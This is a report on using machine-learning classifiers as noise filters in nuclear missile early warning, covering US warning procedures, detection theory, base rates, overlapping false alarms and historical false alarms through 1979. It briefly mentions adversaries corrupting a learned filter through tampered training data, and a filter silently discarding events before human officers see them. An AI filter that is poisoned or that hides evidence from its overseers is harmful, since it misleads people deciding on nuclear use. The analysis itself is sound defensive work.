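# Machine learning as a noise filter in nuclear early warning

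## How missile-attack warning works and where noise enters it

A nuclear early warning system is a network of satellites, radars, computers and command centres that watches for missile launches and alerts a government to an attack while there is still time to respond. The United States and Canada built a line of Arctic radars against Soviet bombers in the 1950s, and the US Air Force added missile-warning radars in the 1960s and infrared satellites in the 1970s, according to *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, a primer from a US think tank (Cortino and Murphy, 2026). NC3 systems carry warnings to leaders and orders to forces. Russia and China also operate warning satellites. Nearly everything these sensors pick up is harmless, so warning systems depend on filters, which are automated steps that remove data, lower its priority or clean it before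 a person sees it.

Machine learning offers a new way to filter noise out of early-warning data. It could reduce false alarms, which are warnings of events that are not happening, for people who may have less than half an hour to decide about nuclear war. A false alarm about a single missile launch is a very different mistake from a false alarm about a whole attack. The filter could also discard a real signal and cause a miss, which is a real event that the system fails to report.

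Most public documents on the subject are American. The most detailed is Strategic Instruction 534-16, an internal order of US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for US nuclear forces. It is dated September 2011, and the command released it with deletions in 2018. Hayes (2026) quotes it at length in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* and warns that newer procedures may have replaced it. The basic arrangement seems to have lasted, though. A directive from Space Operations Command (2022), the part of the US Space Force that runs the sensors, places warning units in the same Integrated Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment system that the 2011 instruction covers.

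### From a hot plume to a president

A ballistic missile's motors burn only during the first minutes of flight. While they burn, infrared satellites can detect the exhaust plume, and the system compares the plume's heat signature with those recorded from earlier missiles. Software links successive detections that seem to come from one moving object into a track. The track gives a launch point and heading, which provide a first estimate of where the missile might land. When two satellites view the same plume from different angles, which Strategic Command calls stereo coverage, the system can locate the plume in three dimensions.

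When the motors stop, the plume disappears and the ground radars take over, tracking the object itself by its radio echo. These radars are in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, North Dakota, Greenland and the United Kingdom. Confirming an attack with two sensor types that rely on different physics is called dual phenomenology. Sunlight on a cloud may resemble a plume in the infrared, but it gives no radar echo on a missile's path. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, described the two-sensor check as a fundamental feature of the US design.

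Accounts differ on when a second sensor must confirm the threat. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* that a US alert goes out only after two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. In Hart and Goldwater's account, the satellites alone start the process. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, also suggests that satellite indications alone "might be sufficient to wake the President". The most likely reading is that two-sensor confirmation supports the final verdict on an attack but is not required for the first call to the command posts. Waiting for the radars would delay that call by several minutes.

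Strategic Command calls the steps up to this point detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means picking out a launch or a nuclear explosion against a noisy background. Discrimination means separating launches that threaten the United States or its interests from those that do not, and notification means sending the result to command centres.

People make the judgements from there. A team called the Missile and Space Domain correlates the reports and makes a recommendation to the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command, who assesses whether North America is under attack. Regional US commanders report on attacks in their own areas, and Strategic Command takes over the assessment if the responsible commander cannot give one.

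Threatening or ambiguous data lead to a conference call between command posts, for which Hart and Goldwater describe three levels. Duty officers first hold a missile display conference to evaluate the sensor data. If the NORAD commander sees a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and directs the first steps to protect the forces. The last level, the missile attack conference, includes the president.

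The senators also published counts of these conferences, which fall steeply as the apparent threat becomes more serious. From January 1979 to the end of June 1980 there were 3,703 routine display conferences, about seven a day, and another 147 on detections that might have threatened North America. There were four threat assessment conferences in the same period, and nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference. Hayes finds no equivalent current figures in public.

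The president decides how to respond to an attack warning. Hays distinguishes three options: retaliating on confirmed warning of a large attack, retaliating after the first nuclear explosions, and riding out the whole attack before retaliating. The first option, launch on warning, means firing nuclear weapons after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has exploded. The United States deliberately leaves open which option it would choose. A false alarm is most dangerous under launch on warning, because the president would retaliate before any explosion had confirmed the attack.

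US nuclear forces also work under what Cortino and Murphy call the "always/never" requirement. Forces must always be able to carry out a president's order, and a weapon must never go off by accident or without that order. This protects well against a lost or forged order, but much less against a genuine order based on a false warning.

### How much time each step has

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes from launch to impact, according to Hart and Goldwater. That is the firmest official timing figure, and the figures for the separate steps are less well supported.

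| Step | Time in public sources | Standing of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | "Shortly after launch"; within minutes of liftoff | Official wording without a number (Hart and Goldwater); analysts' description (Cortino and Murphy) |
| Radars detect submarine-launched missiles | Within minutes of launch | Official, 1980 (Hart and Goldwater) |
| Radars detect intercontinental missiles | Several minutes later | Official, 1980 (Hart and Goldwater) |
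| Assessment, conferences and decision | No separate figures | Neither Hart and Goldwater's sequence nor Hays's scenario divides this time |
| Total warning before impact | 15–30 minutes for intercontinental attack; only minutes for submarine-launched, regional or hypersonic missiles | Analyst's estimate (Hays) |

The table leaves blank the part that matters most to a president. Any time a warning centre spends on a doubtful track leaves less for the conferences and the decision. The senators also wrote a classified version of their report, and the public one uses words like "short" where a reader would want a number.

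Hart and Goldwater point out that submarine-launched missiles could destroy much of the ground-based warning and command network early in an attack, so the full system might work only for a short period after detection. A filter that waits for more evidence may reduce false alarms but still do harm if it uses up that time. Hays sees a possible benefit, since clearer warning data could leave more time for longer conferences among more people. But he reports that other experts fear that using automated aids at this stage would raise the risk of miscalculation.

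### Strategic and theatre warning

The same satellites serve two missions with opposite tolerances for error. Strategic missile warning covers threats such as an attack on North America and goes to national leaders. Strategic Command requires it to be "timely, accurate, continuous, unambiguous". Theatre warning covers shorter-range missiles aimed at forces and allies within a region. Those missiles arrive so quickly that regional commanders have chosen what the instruction calls "assured" warning, in which operators report as fast as possible and accept more false reports as a result.

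A threshold is the score above which a system reports an event, and lowering it gives fewer misses but more false alarms. The instruction describes the relationship between doing the job and producing anomalous reports as adjustable, but adds that "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". Hart and Goldwater had made the same complaint three decades earlier. They said the sensors had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch without flooding the system with irrelevant information, and called getting that balance right "a continuing problem".

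A control station in Colorado processes the satellite data for both missions and sends strategic reports over one network and theatre reports over another. A learned filter at that station would therefore need two thresholds, or one group of users would get the wrong balance between false alarms and missed launches. Operators would also have to keep the categories apart. The instruction lists "event mistyping" among reporting errors, which can mean putting a theatre missile in the wrong warning category. Hayes worries that regional events can now reach the central system within seconds or minutes, whereas looser links between commands used to dampen such errors.

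The other errors on the list correspond fairly well to the general vocabulary. A "false report" is a released report of a missile event that did not occur or did not meet the release criteria. A "mission failure" is a miss, in which no operator released a report of a qualifying event. A "double release" reports one real missile under two track numbers, so that one launch looks like two. In peacetime, theatre operators have to take two separate actions to send a missile report, which guards against accidental release. In a crisis, when a mistaken report would do the most damage, the site commander may drop the second action.

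Some performance standards are public. For each sensor type, strategic coverage is rated green when the sensors cover at least 75% of the threat area, yellow from 25% up to 75%, and red below 25%. Theatre units must immediately report any change in capability that lasts, or is expected to last, more than two minutes. Ten measures of effectiveness would be far more useful for judging a filter, but Strategic Command deleted them from the released text. Hayes suggests that they relate to criteria such as message delay and the time needed for two-sensor confirmation, and all the criteria he names are measures of time.

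The word "unambiguous" recurs in US documents. The U.S. Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2015) describes conferencing meant to quickly build "a single, unambiguous missile event picture". Hayes objects that real information is normally degraded, and that procedures which assume otherwise are probably misleading "if not delusional". His objection is right for filters, because software can produce a clean display either by resolving a doubt or by deleting the evidence for it, and the duty officer would see the same screen in both cases.

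### Four different things called noise

To engineers, denoising means separating a wanted signal from everything else. In missile warning, "everything else" covers four quite different problems, and a tool that handles one may not help with the others.

Noise ordinarily means sensor clutter. The instruction gives aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites as examples. Satellite returns can resemble a missile's. Clutter enters at detection, when a sensor registers a signal although there is no missile. Better analysis of the raw measurement can in principle show that there is none.

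Real but harmless events enter at the same step, even though the sensor has detected them correctly. A space launch produces a true rocket plume, a missile test produces a true missile track, and jet afterburners can be hot enough to register. Telling these events apart from an attack, known as discrimination, requires a trajectory and usually some context, such as a launch notice. Strategic Command categorizes domestic and cooperative launches in advance, according to how likely its sensors are to detect them and whether they could become reportable. Foreign launches are less predictable. Hayes, relying on a video documentary, reports that six to 20 missiles are typical for an uneventful shift at the Colorado satellite station, compared with hundreds in a day during recent wars. Training a filter to treat all of these events as background would be a serious error, because a harmless launch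 and the first launch of an attack may look alike for the first minutes.

Faults and test data can also introduce noise inside the warning system, after the sensors. NORAD spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that a computer or communications device might send out false information two or three times a year, though nobody kept records before June 1980, when a faulty chip put imaginary missiles on command-post displays. Cleaning the sensor data cannot catch this kind of noise because the false data never passed through a sensor, but comparing the processed data with the direct sensor feed can. After the 1980 faults, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bombers, was told to make this comparison with NORAD's data. The system also creates some noise by design, because ground stations send each message over both a fast link and a slower, more survivable one. A program deletes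 the second copy so that it does not count as a new event.

The fourth problem is deliberate deception. Hays names decoys and false alarms induced by cyberattack among the things that software must distinguish from genuine launches, and Cortino and Murphy include "AI-enabled deception" in the conditions that US nuclear communications must withstand. Deception can enter at any step. A decoy acts on the sensor, an intruder can insert messages into the network, and an adversary who tampers with training data can corrupt a learned filter before it goes into use. Unlike an aurora, an opponent can study a filter and look for inputs that it gets wrong. The opponent may want the system to miss a real attack rather than raise a false alarm. Public evidence on deception is limited. Of the four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980, two followed detections of real objects, two followed errors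 inside the warning system, and none involved known deception.

### What a classifier is, and where one could sit

A classifier is a program that sorts things into categories. In the older kind, an engineer writes the rule, such as "report any source brighter than this that keeps moving for longer than that". With machine learning, developers collect many past examples, label each one ("missile", "sunlight on cloud") and run a procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. The trained program then gives each new detection a score. Suppose a track scores 0.83 for "missile". The system would report it if the threshold were 0.8 but not if it were 0.9. The score alone doesn't show that 83% of such tracks are missiles. Testers have to check separately how closely the scores match actual frequencies, a property called calibration. Nobody has recordings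 of a large nuclear attack, so developers have to take their examples from tests, space launches and simulations.

Automatic sorting long predates these methods. The early missile-warning radars used automated processing to filter cluttered returns, and the satellites of the 1970s recognized heat signatures automatically, as Hays notes. On 23 September 2025 a warning squadron in Colorado accepted a new system for processing satellite data. Space Operations Command says the system improves speed and accuracy, but its announcement contains no error rates and no mention of machine learning.

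A learned classifier could be used at four points in the chain. The first is the cleaning of raw sensor data, where Saltini and colleagues think pattern recognition could separate normal activity from possible threats faster than present methods. A classifier here would work mainly on clutter. Its mistakes would be the hardest to notice, because later steps never receive the data it discards. At the second point, a classifier could score whole tracks as real or false, and US developers have already built learned software for this. A track holds more evidence than a single flash, and an operator can still look at a low-scoring track if the system keeps it on the screen.

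The next step is sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate or verdict. Saltini and colleagues expect AI-driven fusion to reduce false positives and speed up confirmation, although they infer this from public documents about largely classified systems. Specialists disagree about whether a model that combines infrared and radar data early on leaves two independent confirmations or only one.

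The last place is where reports are ranked or summarised for senior people. Staff at the US Missile Warning Center now do this by voice for theatre users. They confirm what happened, give a worst case and identify reports they know to be false. A program that drafted or ordered these summaries would not process sensor data, but it would affect what a commander hears first.

None of these jobs is a launch decision. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2010) list warning and attack assessment, conferencing, and emergency actions as separate functions of nuclear command, and Saltini and colleagues stress that present decision aids process information and suggest options without authority to launch. US policy goes further. In a March 2025 statement to the Senate, which Hays quotes, the head of Strategic Command promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's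 decisions on nuclear use. With a filter in the chain, the promise about informing decisions is harder to keep than the one about carrying them out, because duty officers can question only the warnings that reach them, and the software may have dropped an event at the first step.

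## What detection theory says about filtering for a very rare event

Detection theory is the mathematics of how often a filter will discard a real signal, and how many false alarms a user must accept to prevent that. McMaster University's *Signal Detection Theory Handout* introduces the subject with a radiologist looking for a tumour on a scan. The radiologist can correctly report a tumour (a hit), overlook one (a miss), report one that isn't there (a false alarm), or correctly report nothing. The same four outcomes are possible for every track a missile-warning filter assesses. Hospitals see enough tumours to count all four, but there has never been a real nuclear attack from which to count a warning system's hits and misses.

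### Moving the threshold and improving the filter

A classifier tends to give missiles higher scores than harmless objects, but the two groups overlap, so any threshold lets some harmless tracks through and stops some missiles. An engineer can draw a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve by lowering the threshold step by step and plotting the share of missiles detected against the share of harmless tracks wrongly reported. The curve runs from the corner where the system reports nothing to the corner where it reports everything. Random guessing produces a straight diagonal, while a good classifier's curve bends towards the corner where the system would detect every missile and raise no false alarms.

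The table compares two hypothetical programs. In both, the scores for missiles and for harmless tracks follow bell curves of equal width. The averages of the two curves are four standard deviations apart in the weaker program and five in the stronger one.

| Missiles detected | Harmless tracks reported by the weaker program | Harmless tracks reported by the stronger program |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.33% | 0.01% |
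| 99% | 4.7% | 0.37% |
| 99.9% | 18% | 2.8% |

Moving down a column lowers the threshold, so the program misses fewer missiles but reports more harmless tracks. These trade-offs lie on a single curve, and the better discrimination shown across a row shifts the whole curve. At 99% detection, the stronger program reports about a thirteenth as many harmless tracks as the weaker one.

The encyclopedia article *Detection theory* illustrates a change of threshold with a sentry. In wartime the sentry may notice fainter signs than in peacetime, with the same eyesight, but is also more likely to mistake something innocent for a threat. A developer can likewise halve a filter's false alarms just by raising its threshold, so a buyer who hears of such a reduction also needs to know what happened to the detection rate.

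Marsh (1985) argued in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, that making either false alarms or missed attacks less likely always makes the other more likely. That is true along a single receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve but not in general, and Marsh's own results depend on a second sensor type, which moves the curve.

### When a system should report

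The choice of threshold depends on how likely an attack was before the evidence arrived and on how much harm each mistake would do. It also depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if the event is real than if it is not. If a certain kind of track appears 50 times as often in attacks as in harmless activity, its likelihood ratio is 50. To keep the expected harm as low as possible, a system should report when:

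likelihood ratio > [P(no attack) / P(attack)] × [(cost of false alarm − cost of correct silence) / (cost of miss − cost of correct alarm)]

The formula comes from comparing the extra harm of staying silent during an attack, relative to a correct alarm, with the extra harm of reporting an attack when there is none, relative to correct silence. Reporting is better when the extra harm of silence, multiplied by the probability of an attack, exceeds the extra harm of reporting, multiplied by the probability of no attack. By Bayes's rule, the odds of an attack after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Substituting these odds and rearranging gives the formula. An attack does harm even after a correct alarm, because warning doesn't stop the missiles, so only the harm that a warning could prevent counts in favour of reporting.

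Rarity and harm have opposite effects on how much evidence the system needs. If the probability of attack is 1 in 1,000, the first bracket is 999 and the system needs strong evidence. If a miss is far worse than a false alarm, the second bracket is a small fraction and weaker evidence is enough. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* applies this kind of reasoning to Pearl Harbor, where each possible Japanese attack seemed fairly unlikely but would have had consequences severe enough to affect the decision to warn.

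### Why a duty officer and a president need different thresholds

The same formula implies that the system should issue an alert once the probability of attack, given all the evidence, exceeds *r*/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the ratio of costs in the second bracket.

A false alarm takes a duty officer a few minutes to check, but a miss may mean that nobody higher up hears of the attack in time. If a miss is 100,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the officer should look at any track with more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being part of an attack.

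The balance of harms is very different for an alert to the president, who might respond to a false alert by launching and so start a nuclear war. A miss at this stage is also less harmful than it first appears, since a president who doesn't launch on warning could still retaliate after the first explosions. If a mistaken launch were ten times as harmful as failing to launch in time, a launch would be justified only if the evidence made an attack at least 91% probable. The threshold for waking the president lies between those two figures and depends on how likely a false alert is to lead to a launch.

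Nobody has good evidence on whether a president would see through a false warning. For their model of wars that begin with a false alarm, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, found one relevant case from a period of low tension. In 1995, Russian leaders received warning of a Norwegian scientific rocket and did not launch. From that case they derived a range of probabilities of a launch that averages one in three. They had no cases from a crisis, so they treated every value from zero to one as equally likely. These estimates reflect a lack of data and give a designer no grounds for assuming that a president would recognize a false warning.

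The US system of conferences already works as a series of rising thresholds. Marsh obtained NORAD figures for 1977 to 1983 that add up to 17,796 routine display conferences, 999 conferences on possible threats and six threat assessment conferences. Both RAND and Barrett's group model false alarms as passing through several such levels. A filter at the sensor end should therefore have a threshold low enough to suit the duty officer's needs. If its designers aim for the certainty a president would want, the filter will remove tracks that the officer should have examined.

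### What processing can and cannot add

Under the data-processing inequality from information theory, if a filter computes its output from sensor data alone, the output cannot contain more information about the source than the sensor data did. The best possible decision rule based on the filtered data cannot have a higher ROC curve than the best possible rule based on the raw data. If a distant plume and sunlight on a cloud produced identical pixels, no amount of training would enable a filter to tell them apart.

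Existing methods may fall well short of that limit. An operator cannot read a stream of raw infrared frames, and an engineer's rule might use only brightness and movement. A learned program could also use information already in the data about how a plume's brightness changes from second to second. Its training examples show what plumes and clutter generally look like, but they add no information about the object in view. Only new data about that object, such as a launch notice or a second satellite's view, can raise the limit.

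Filtering can also discard information that would be useful in combination. Suppose a satellite track and a radar track of the same object each have a likelihood ratio of 100. If the two sensors make their errors independently, the ratios multiply to 10,000. But if a filter at each station drops everything below 1,000, the command centre receives neither track. Stations can avoid this by passing on their scores rather than a yes or no.

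The absence of a signal can also be evidence. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* concludes that the Japanese fleet's radio silence before Pearl Harbor carried considerable information, which analysts misread at the time. In missile warning, if a radar would detect a real attack 99% of the time, an empty screen when an attack should be visible cuts the odds of an attack by a factor of about 100. This inference holds only if the people watching the screen know that the radar is running and that no filter has removed the track.

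### How often an alarm would be real

Some detection systems pass their tests but disappoint their users. Cazares, in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, describes this problem with air cargo screeners and equipment for finding improvised bombs, which operators may come to ignore or even switch off. Developers measure how many threats a system detects and how many harmless items it flags, but operators see only the alarms and want to know how many are real. That depends heavily on the base rate, which is how often the event occurs.

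Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of a nuclear attack is 1 in 1,000 a year, and that an early warning system detects 99% of attacks and produces one serious false alarm a year. Over 1,000 years, one would expect 1,000 false alarms and one attack, which the system would almost certainly detect. Any given alarm would then have about a 0.1% chance of being real. If a better filter reduced false alarms to one every ten years, there would be 100 of them over the same period. The chance that an alarm was real would rise tenfold, to about 1%, so about 99 in 100 alarms would still be false.

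If a second, independent sensor wrongly confirms only 1 in 1,000 of the first sensor's false alarms, then at one false alarm a year, 1,000 years would produce one confirmed false alarm and roughly one confirmed attack. A confirmed alarm would therefore have about a 50% chance of being real, which a filter on one sensor could not easily match.

The gain from a second sensor depends on its errors being independent of the first sensor's. If 5% of the false alarms have a cause that affects both sensors, 50 of the 1,000 will pass the second check automatically, and about one more will pass by chance. The probability that a confirmed alarm is real then drops from about 50% to about 2%. Eliminating the second sensor's chance errors would hardly help, because the 50 shared errors would remain. Reducing the proportion of false alarms with a shared cause from 5% to 0.1% would raise the probability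 to about 33%. A learned filter that processes the data from both sensors could itself become a shared cause of false alarms.

Alarms that are real only 2% of the time are still worth having because a duty officer should investigate every one, even though none would justify a president's decision to launch.

Base rates also affect what a classifier's score means. Developers often train a classifier on similar numbers of positive and negative examples, because it would otherwise have too few examples of the rare class to learn from. Suppose a classifier is trained on equal numbers of attack tracks and harmless tracks, and gives a new track a score of 0.83. Even if the score is calibrated for that training mixture, it amounts to a likelihood ratio of only about 5. If the odds before the evidence were 1 in 1,000, the probability of an attack would be about 0.5%. An officer who read the score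 as an 83% chance of attack would overestimate the probability by a factor of more than 160.

In reality, harmless events outnumber attacks by even more. Marsh's figures work out at about 2,500 routine display conferences a year. If each of these stands for one harmless event, an attack probability of 1 in 1,000 a year means one attack for every 2.5 million harmless events. For half its alarms to be right, a filter working alone could falsely flag only about 1 in 2.5 million harmless events. The stronger program in the table above, set to detect 99% of missiles, falsely flags about 1 in 270.

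### When false alarms overlap

Two false alarms can seem to confirm each other if the second arrives before anyone has resolved the first. In *Overlapping False Alarms*, Sennott calculated how often such overlaps should happen using queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. False alarms are the customers, the command system is the only server, and an overlap is a customer who has to wait. If alarms arrive at random, the number of overlaps a year is approximately the square of the number of alarms a year, multiplied by the time needed to resolve each one.

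Sennott counted 1,152 conferences on possible threats between 1977 and 1984, or 144 a year. The average time to resolve them was not public, so she assumed 3.5 minutes, halfway between a reported minimum of one minute and a known case that lasted six. On these figures, two alarms should overlap about once every seven years. She also calculated how often a radar false alarm would begin during an unresolved satellite false alarm, which would defeat dual phenomenology. With 100 false alarms a year from each sensor type, this would happen once every 15 years.

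One of the better arguments for filtering early is that the number of overlaps between alarms is proportional to the square of the alarm rate. A filter that halves the number of false alarms therefore reduces overlaps by three quarters, and it would still halve overlaps if each remaining alarm took twice as long to resolve.

In a response to an earlier version of this work, Marsh objected to the definition of a false alarm. NORAD also convened these conferences for real launches such as Soviet missile tests. Marsh argued that they had become more frequent partly because the sensors were more sensitive, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had revised the criteria for holding them. Marsh counted only the six threat assessment conferences, which she averaged to one a year, and calculated that a double false alarm would occur about once in 19,467 years.

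The two estimates differ by a factor of about 2,700, entirely because Marsh and Sennott define a false alarm differently. Marsh allowed more time for an overlap, counting any second alarm within 27 minutes. But she started from one alarm a year rather than 144, and since the overlap rate depends on the square of the alarm rate, this lowers her estimate by a factor of almost 21,000. Her definition is better for this purpose, because a correctly identified missile test isn't a false alarm about an attack. As she points out, to be convincing, two alarms would also have to agree roughly on where the missiles came from and where they were going. Neither calculation includes that requirement, which would make a convincing overlap rarer still.

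Her figure of 19,467 years has a different weakness. It assumes the two sensor types fail independently. If 5% of false alarms had a shared cause, as in the example above, one false alarm a year would produce a double false alarm about every 20 years. Sennott made the same assumption but warned that the risk would be higher if false alarms tended to cluster.

There are good reasons to expect some clustering. Borning, in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, notes that backup equipment adds complexity and can introduce its own errors. The first space shuttle had four main flight computers running the same software so that the failure of one would not matter. A repair to that software left a 1 in 67 chance that the computers would fail to synchronise when switched on, and this delayed the launch. Unrelated events can also look connected. Bracken, in *Instabilities in the Control of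 Nuclear Forces*, describes a night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis, when four separate reports seemed to show Soviet forces on the move. One of them, of unidentified jets over Turkey, turned out to be a flock of swans. Bracken argues that people took the timing itself as evidence that the reports were connected.

Sennott and Marsh disagreed about how officers on duty would interpret a second alarm. Sennott thought it would tend to corroborate the first, but Marsh thought that if officers had already judged the first alarm false, a second would make them surer that the system was broken. Either could be right, because an attack and a shared fault would both produce two alarms. The second alarm distinguishes an attack from a fault only if a fault is unlikely to affect both sensors, so officers need to know which components and software the sensors share.

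Marsh's model also estimates roughly how long waiting for a second sensor would take. Radar confirmation would arrive three to seven minutes after the satellite's report. Against an intercontinental missile, the president would have about 20 minutes to decide without waiting and at least 17 after waiting. Against a submarine-launched missile, a president who waited would have two and a half minutes at best and possibly none. Marsh still preferred to wait. She estimated that under a policy of launching on a single sensor type, a false alarm would force the president to decide whether to launch nearly once a year.

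### When the chance of an attack is unknown

All of these calculations need a probability of attack, and nobody knows what it is. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* acknowledges that such figures may be "fuzzy" because so little evidence supports them. Published estimates vary widely. *What Are the Odds* (2018) describes the combined probability of nuclear war by three routes as "quite high". Tegmark (2015), in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, reports guesses for the yearly chance of human extinction that range from 0.0001 to more than 1%. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, distinguish 14 ways a nuclear war could begin, only some of which would start with the kind of missile attack a warning system is meant to detect.

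Tegmark considers an accident the most likely cause of nuclear war. If he is right, the chance of a real attack on a country depends partly on how well its opponent handles false alarms.

When a probability is unknown, it makes sense to vary it and see which conclusions change. The table below repeats the illustrative calculation for different probabilities, assuming the first sensor produces one false alarm a year.

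| Chance of attack in a year | Alarm from one sensor is real | Alarm confirmed by an independent sensor is real | Confirmed alarm is real if 5% of false alarms fool both sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 9% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 91% | 16% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% | 99% | 66% |

An alarm from one sensor is probably false in every row, so that conclusion doesn't depend on knowing the probability of attack. Independent confirmation also remains useful whatever that probability is. But a confirmed alarm goes from probably false to almost certainly real as the assumed probability rises. The objection is therefore strongest when the warning looks most convincing.

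The bottom row could represent a severe crisis, since a rate of 1 in 10 a year is slightly less than 1% over a month, and US forces were on heightened alert for 30 days during the Cuban Missile Crisis. The table optimistically assumes that the rate of false alarms stays the same. In a crisis there is more military activity to detect, and commanders look harder for it. If the chance of attack and the number of false alarms both rose tenfold, an alarm from one sensor would be no more likely to be real than before. *Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) estimated that if both superpowers adopted launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises.

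According to the former missile officer Bruce Blair, whose book *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* Barrett and colleagues quote, NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence about whether an attack was likely. Positive indications from any two were enough for a high-confidence warning. In a crisis the intelligence would already be positive, so a single false alarm from either the satellites or the radars could produce such a warning.

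Bayes's rule supports part of this procedure, because the likelihood ratio needed to report an attack should fall when an attack becomes more likely. But counting votes gives political tension the same weight as a radar track, even though it is weaker evidence. In the table, a rise in the yearly chance of attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 multiplies the odds by about 110, while confirmation by an independent sensor multiplies them by about 1,000. A crisis and one sensor give only a 9% chance that the attack is real, but they would have met NORAD's standard for high confidence. Blair also reported that NORAD was so worried about sabotage that it treated an unexplained sensor failure during a crisis as a sign of attack. Under that rule, tension and a broken sensor could have produced a high-confidence warning even if no sensor had detected a missile.

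A learned filter could repeat this mistake less visibly. If developers give it intelligence reports as an input, or set it to raise its scores when tension rises, its output already reflects the crisis. A commander who also considers the crisis then counts it twice. To avoid this, the filter can report a likelihood ratio based on the sensor data alone and leave the probability of attack as a separate figure that people can see and dispute.

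## What past false alarms show about the sources of noise

Two of the five best-known false alarms about a nuclear attack came from NORAD's own computers and communications equipment, so a filter on sensor data could not have caught them. The other three began with something a sensor did detect, but only one of these, a moonrise, would have been easy for software to recognise.

| Case | What the system showed | Cause | How long it lasted | What exposed the error | Would a filter on sensor data have helped? |
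|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, Greenland, October 1960 | A missile attack | Radar echoes from the rising moon | Briefly; no firm public figure | Officers' judgement and a lack of other signs of war | Yes |
| NORAD, November 1979 | A mass attack, including over 200 submarine-launched missiles | Simulated attack data on the live displays | Under six minutes, officially | Satellites and radars showed no missiles | No |
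| NORAD, June 1980 | Two submarine-launched missiles, then changing numbers | A faulty chip in communications equipment | Command posts recognised the error within minutes | Sensors showed nothing, and the command posts' displays disagreed | No |
| Soviet Union, September 1983 | One missile from the United States, then four more | Sunlight reflected from high clouds | Roughly a quarter of an hour | The small number of missiles and the lack of radar confirmation | Perhaps, if developers had examples of the same conditions |
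| Russia, January 1995 | One missile rising from the direction of Norway | A Norwegian research rocket | Several minutes | The rocket's course led away from Russia | Only a little, because the rocket was real |

### The moon over Greenland, 1960

In early October 1960, only a few days after entering service, the US missile-warning radar at Thule picked up echoes from the moon and reported an attack. A radar calculates an object's distance from the time its echo takes to return. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds, and the radar sends many more pulses before it returns. If the processor matches the echo to the latest pulse, it places the object a few thousand kilometres away, where a missile might be.

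Software could have prevented the moon from triggering this alarm, because the moon's position is predictable. Ignoring everything in the moon's direction would be the crudest method, but it would leave a moving gap in the radar's coverage. Varying the interval between pulses works better, because it makes the moon's apparent distance jump about but not a real missile's.

Popular accounts of the Thule alarm say that the computer reported an attack with 99.9% certainty. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, told President Carter that there had been seven false alarms since the radars began operating in 1960, and that the NORAD commander's "assessed confidence" had been "no" in every case. That count presumably includes Thule. Both accounts could be true, since the first describes a machine's output and the second a commander's judgement of it. In the best-known version of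 the story, NORAD's deputy commander asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was and learned that he was in New York. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, confirms only that the alarm came from moon echoes and that people soon understood it to be false.

### A simulated attack, 1979

On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning displays, and the system automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The first press reports said somebody had loaded the wrong tape. According to the National Security Archive, software for testing the computers had somehow passed its data to the live display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

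Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to Carter in a memorandum included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). NORAD staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false. But the main command posts received some data directly from the sensors, and within a minute officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed signs that could not occur in a real mass attack. The satellites and radars were working, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars had detected none of the 200 or more submarine-launched missiles on NORAD's screens. A threat assessment conference judged the attack false in less than six minutes.

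A learned classifier might have made the 1979 false alarm worse. It could well have given the missiles in the test data a high score, because they would have closely resembled the simulated attacks in its training data. The officers needed a record of where the data came from.

Sources disagree about how far US forces reacted. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency airborne command post took off without him. The Union of Concerned Scientists also says that missile crews went on the highest alert and nuclear bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown denied in his memorandum that any nuclear forces raised their alert. His account is the stronger one because he wrote it within two weeks of the event and had access to the commands involved, although he also had an interest in reassuring the president.

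Another story suggests that the alarm came within a minute of reaching Carter. Robert Gates, a future defense secretary, heard it from Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser. Gates wrote that someone phoned Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called again to raise the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was about to wake the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive connects this story with the November alarm, but other histories put that alarm at mid-morning, Washington time, so Gates may have been describing a different night.

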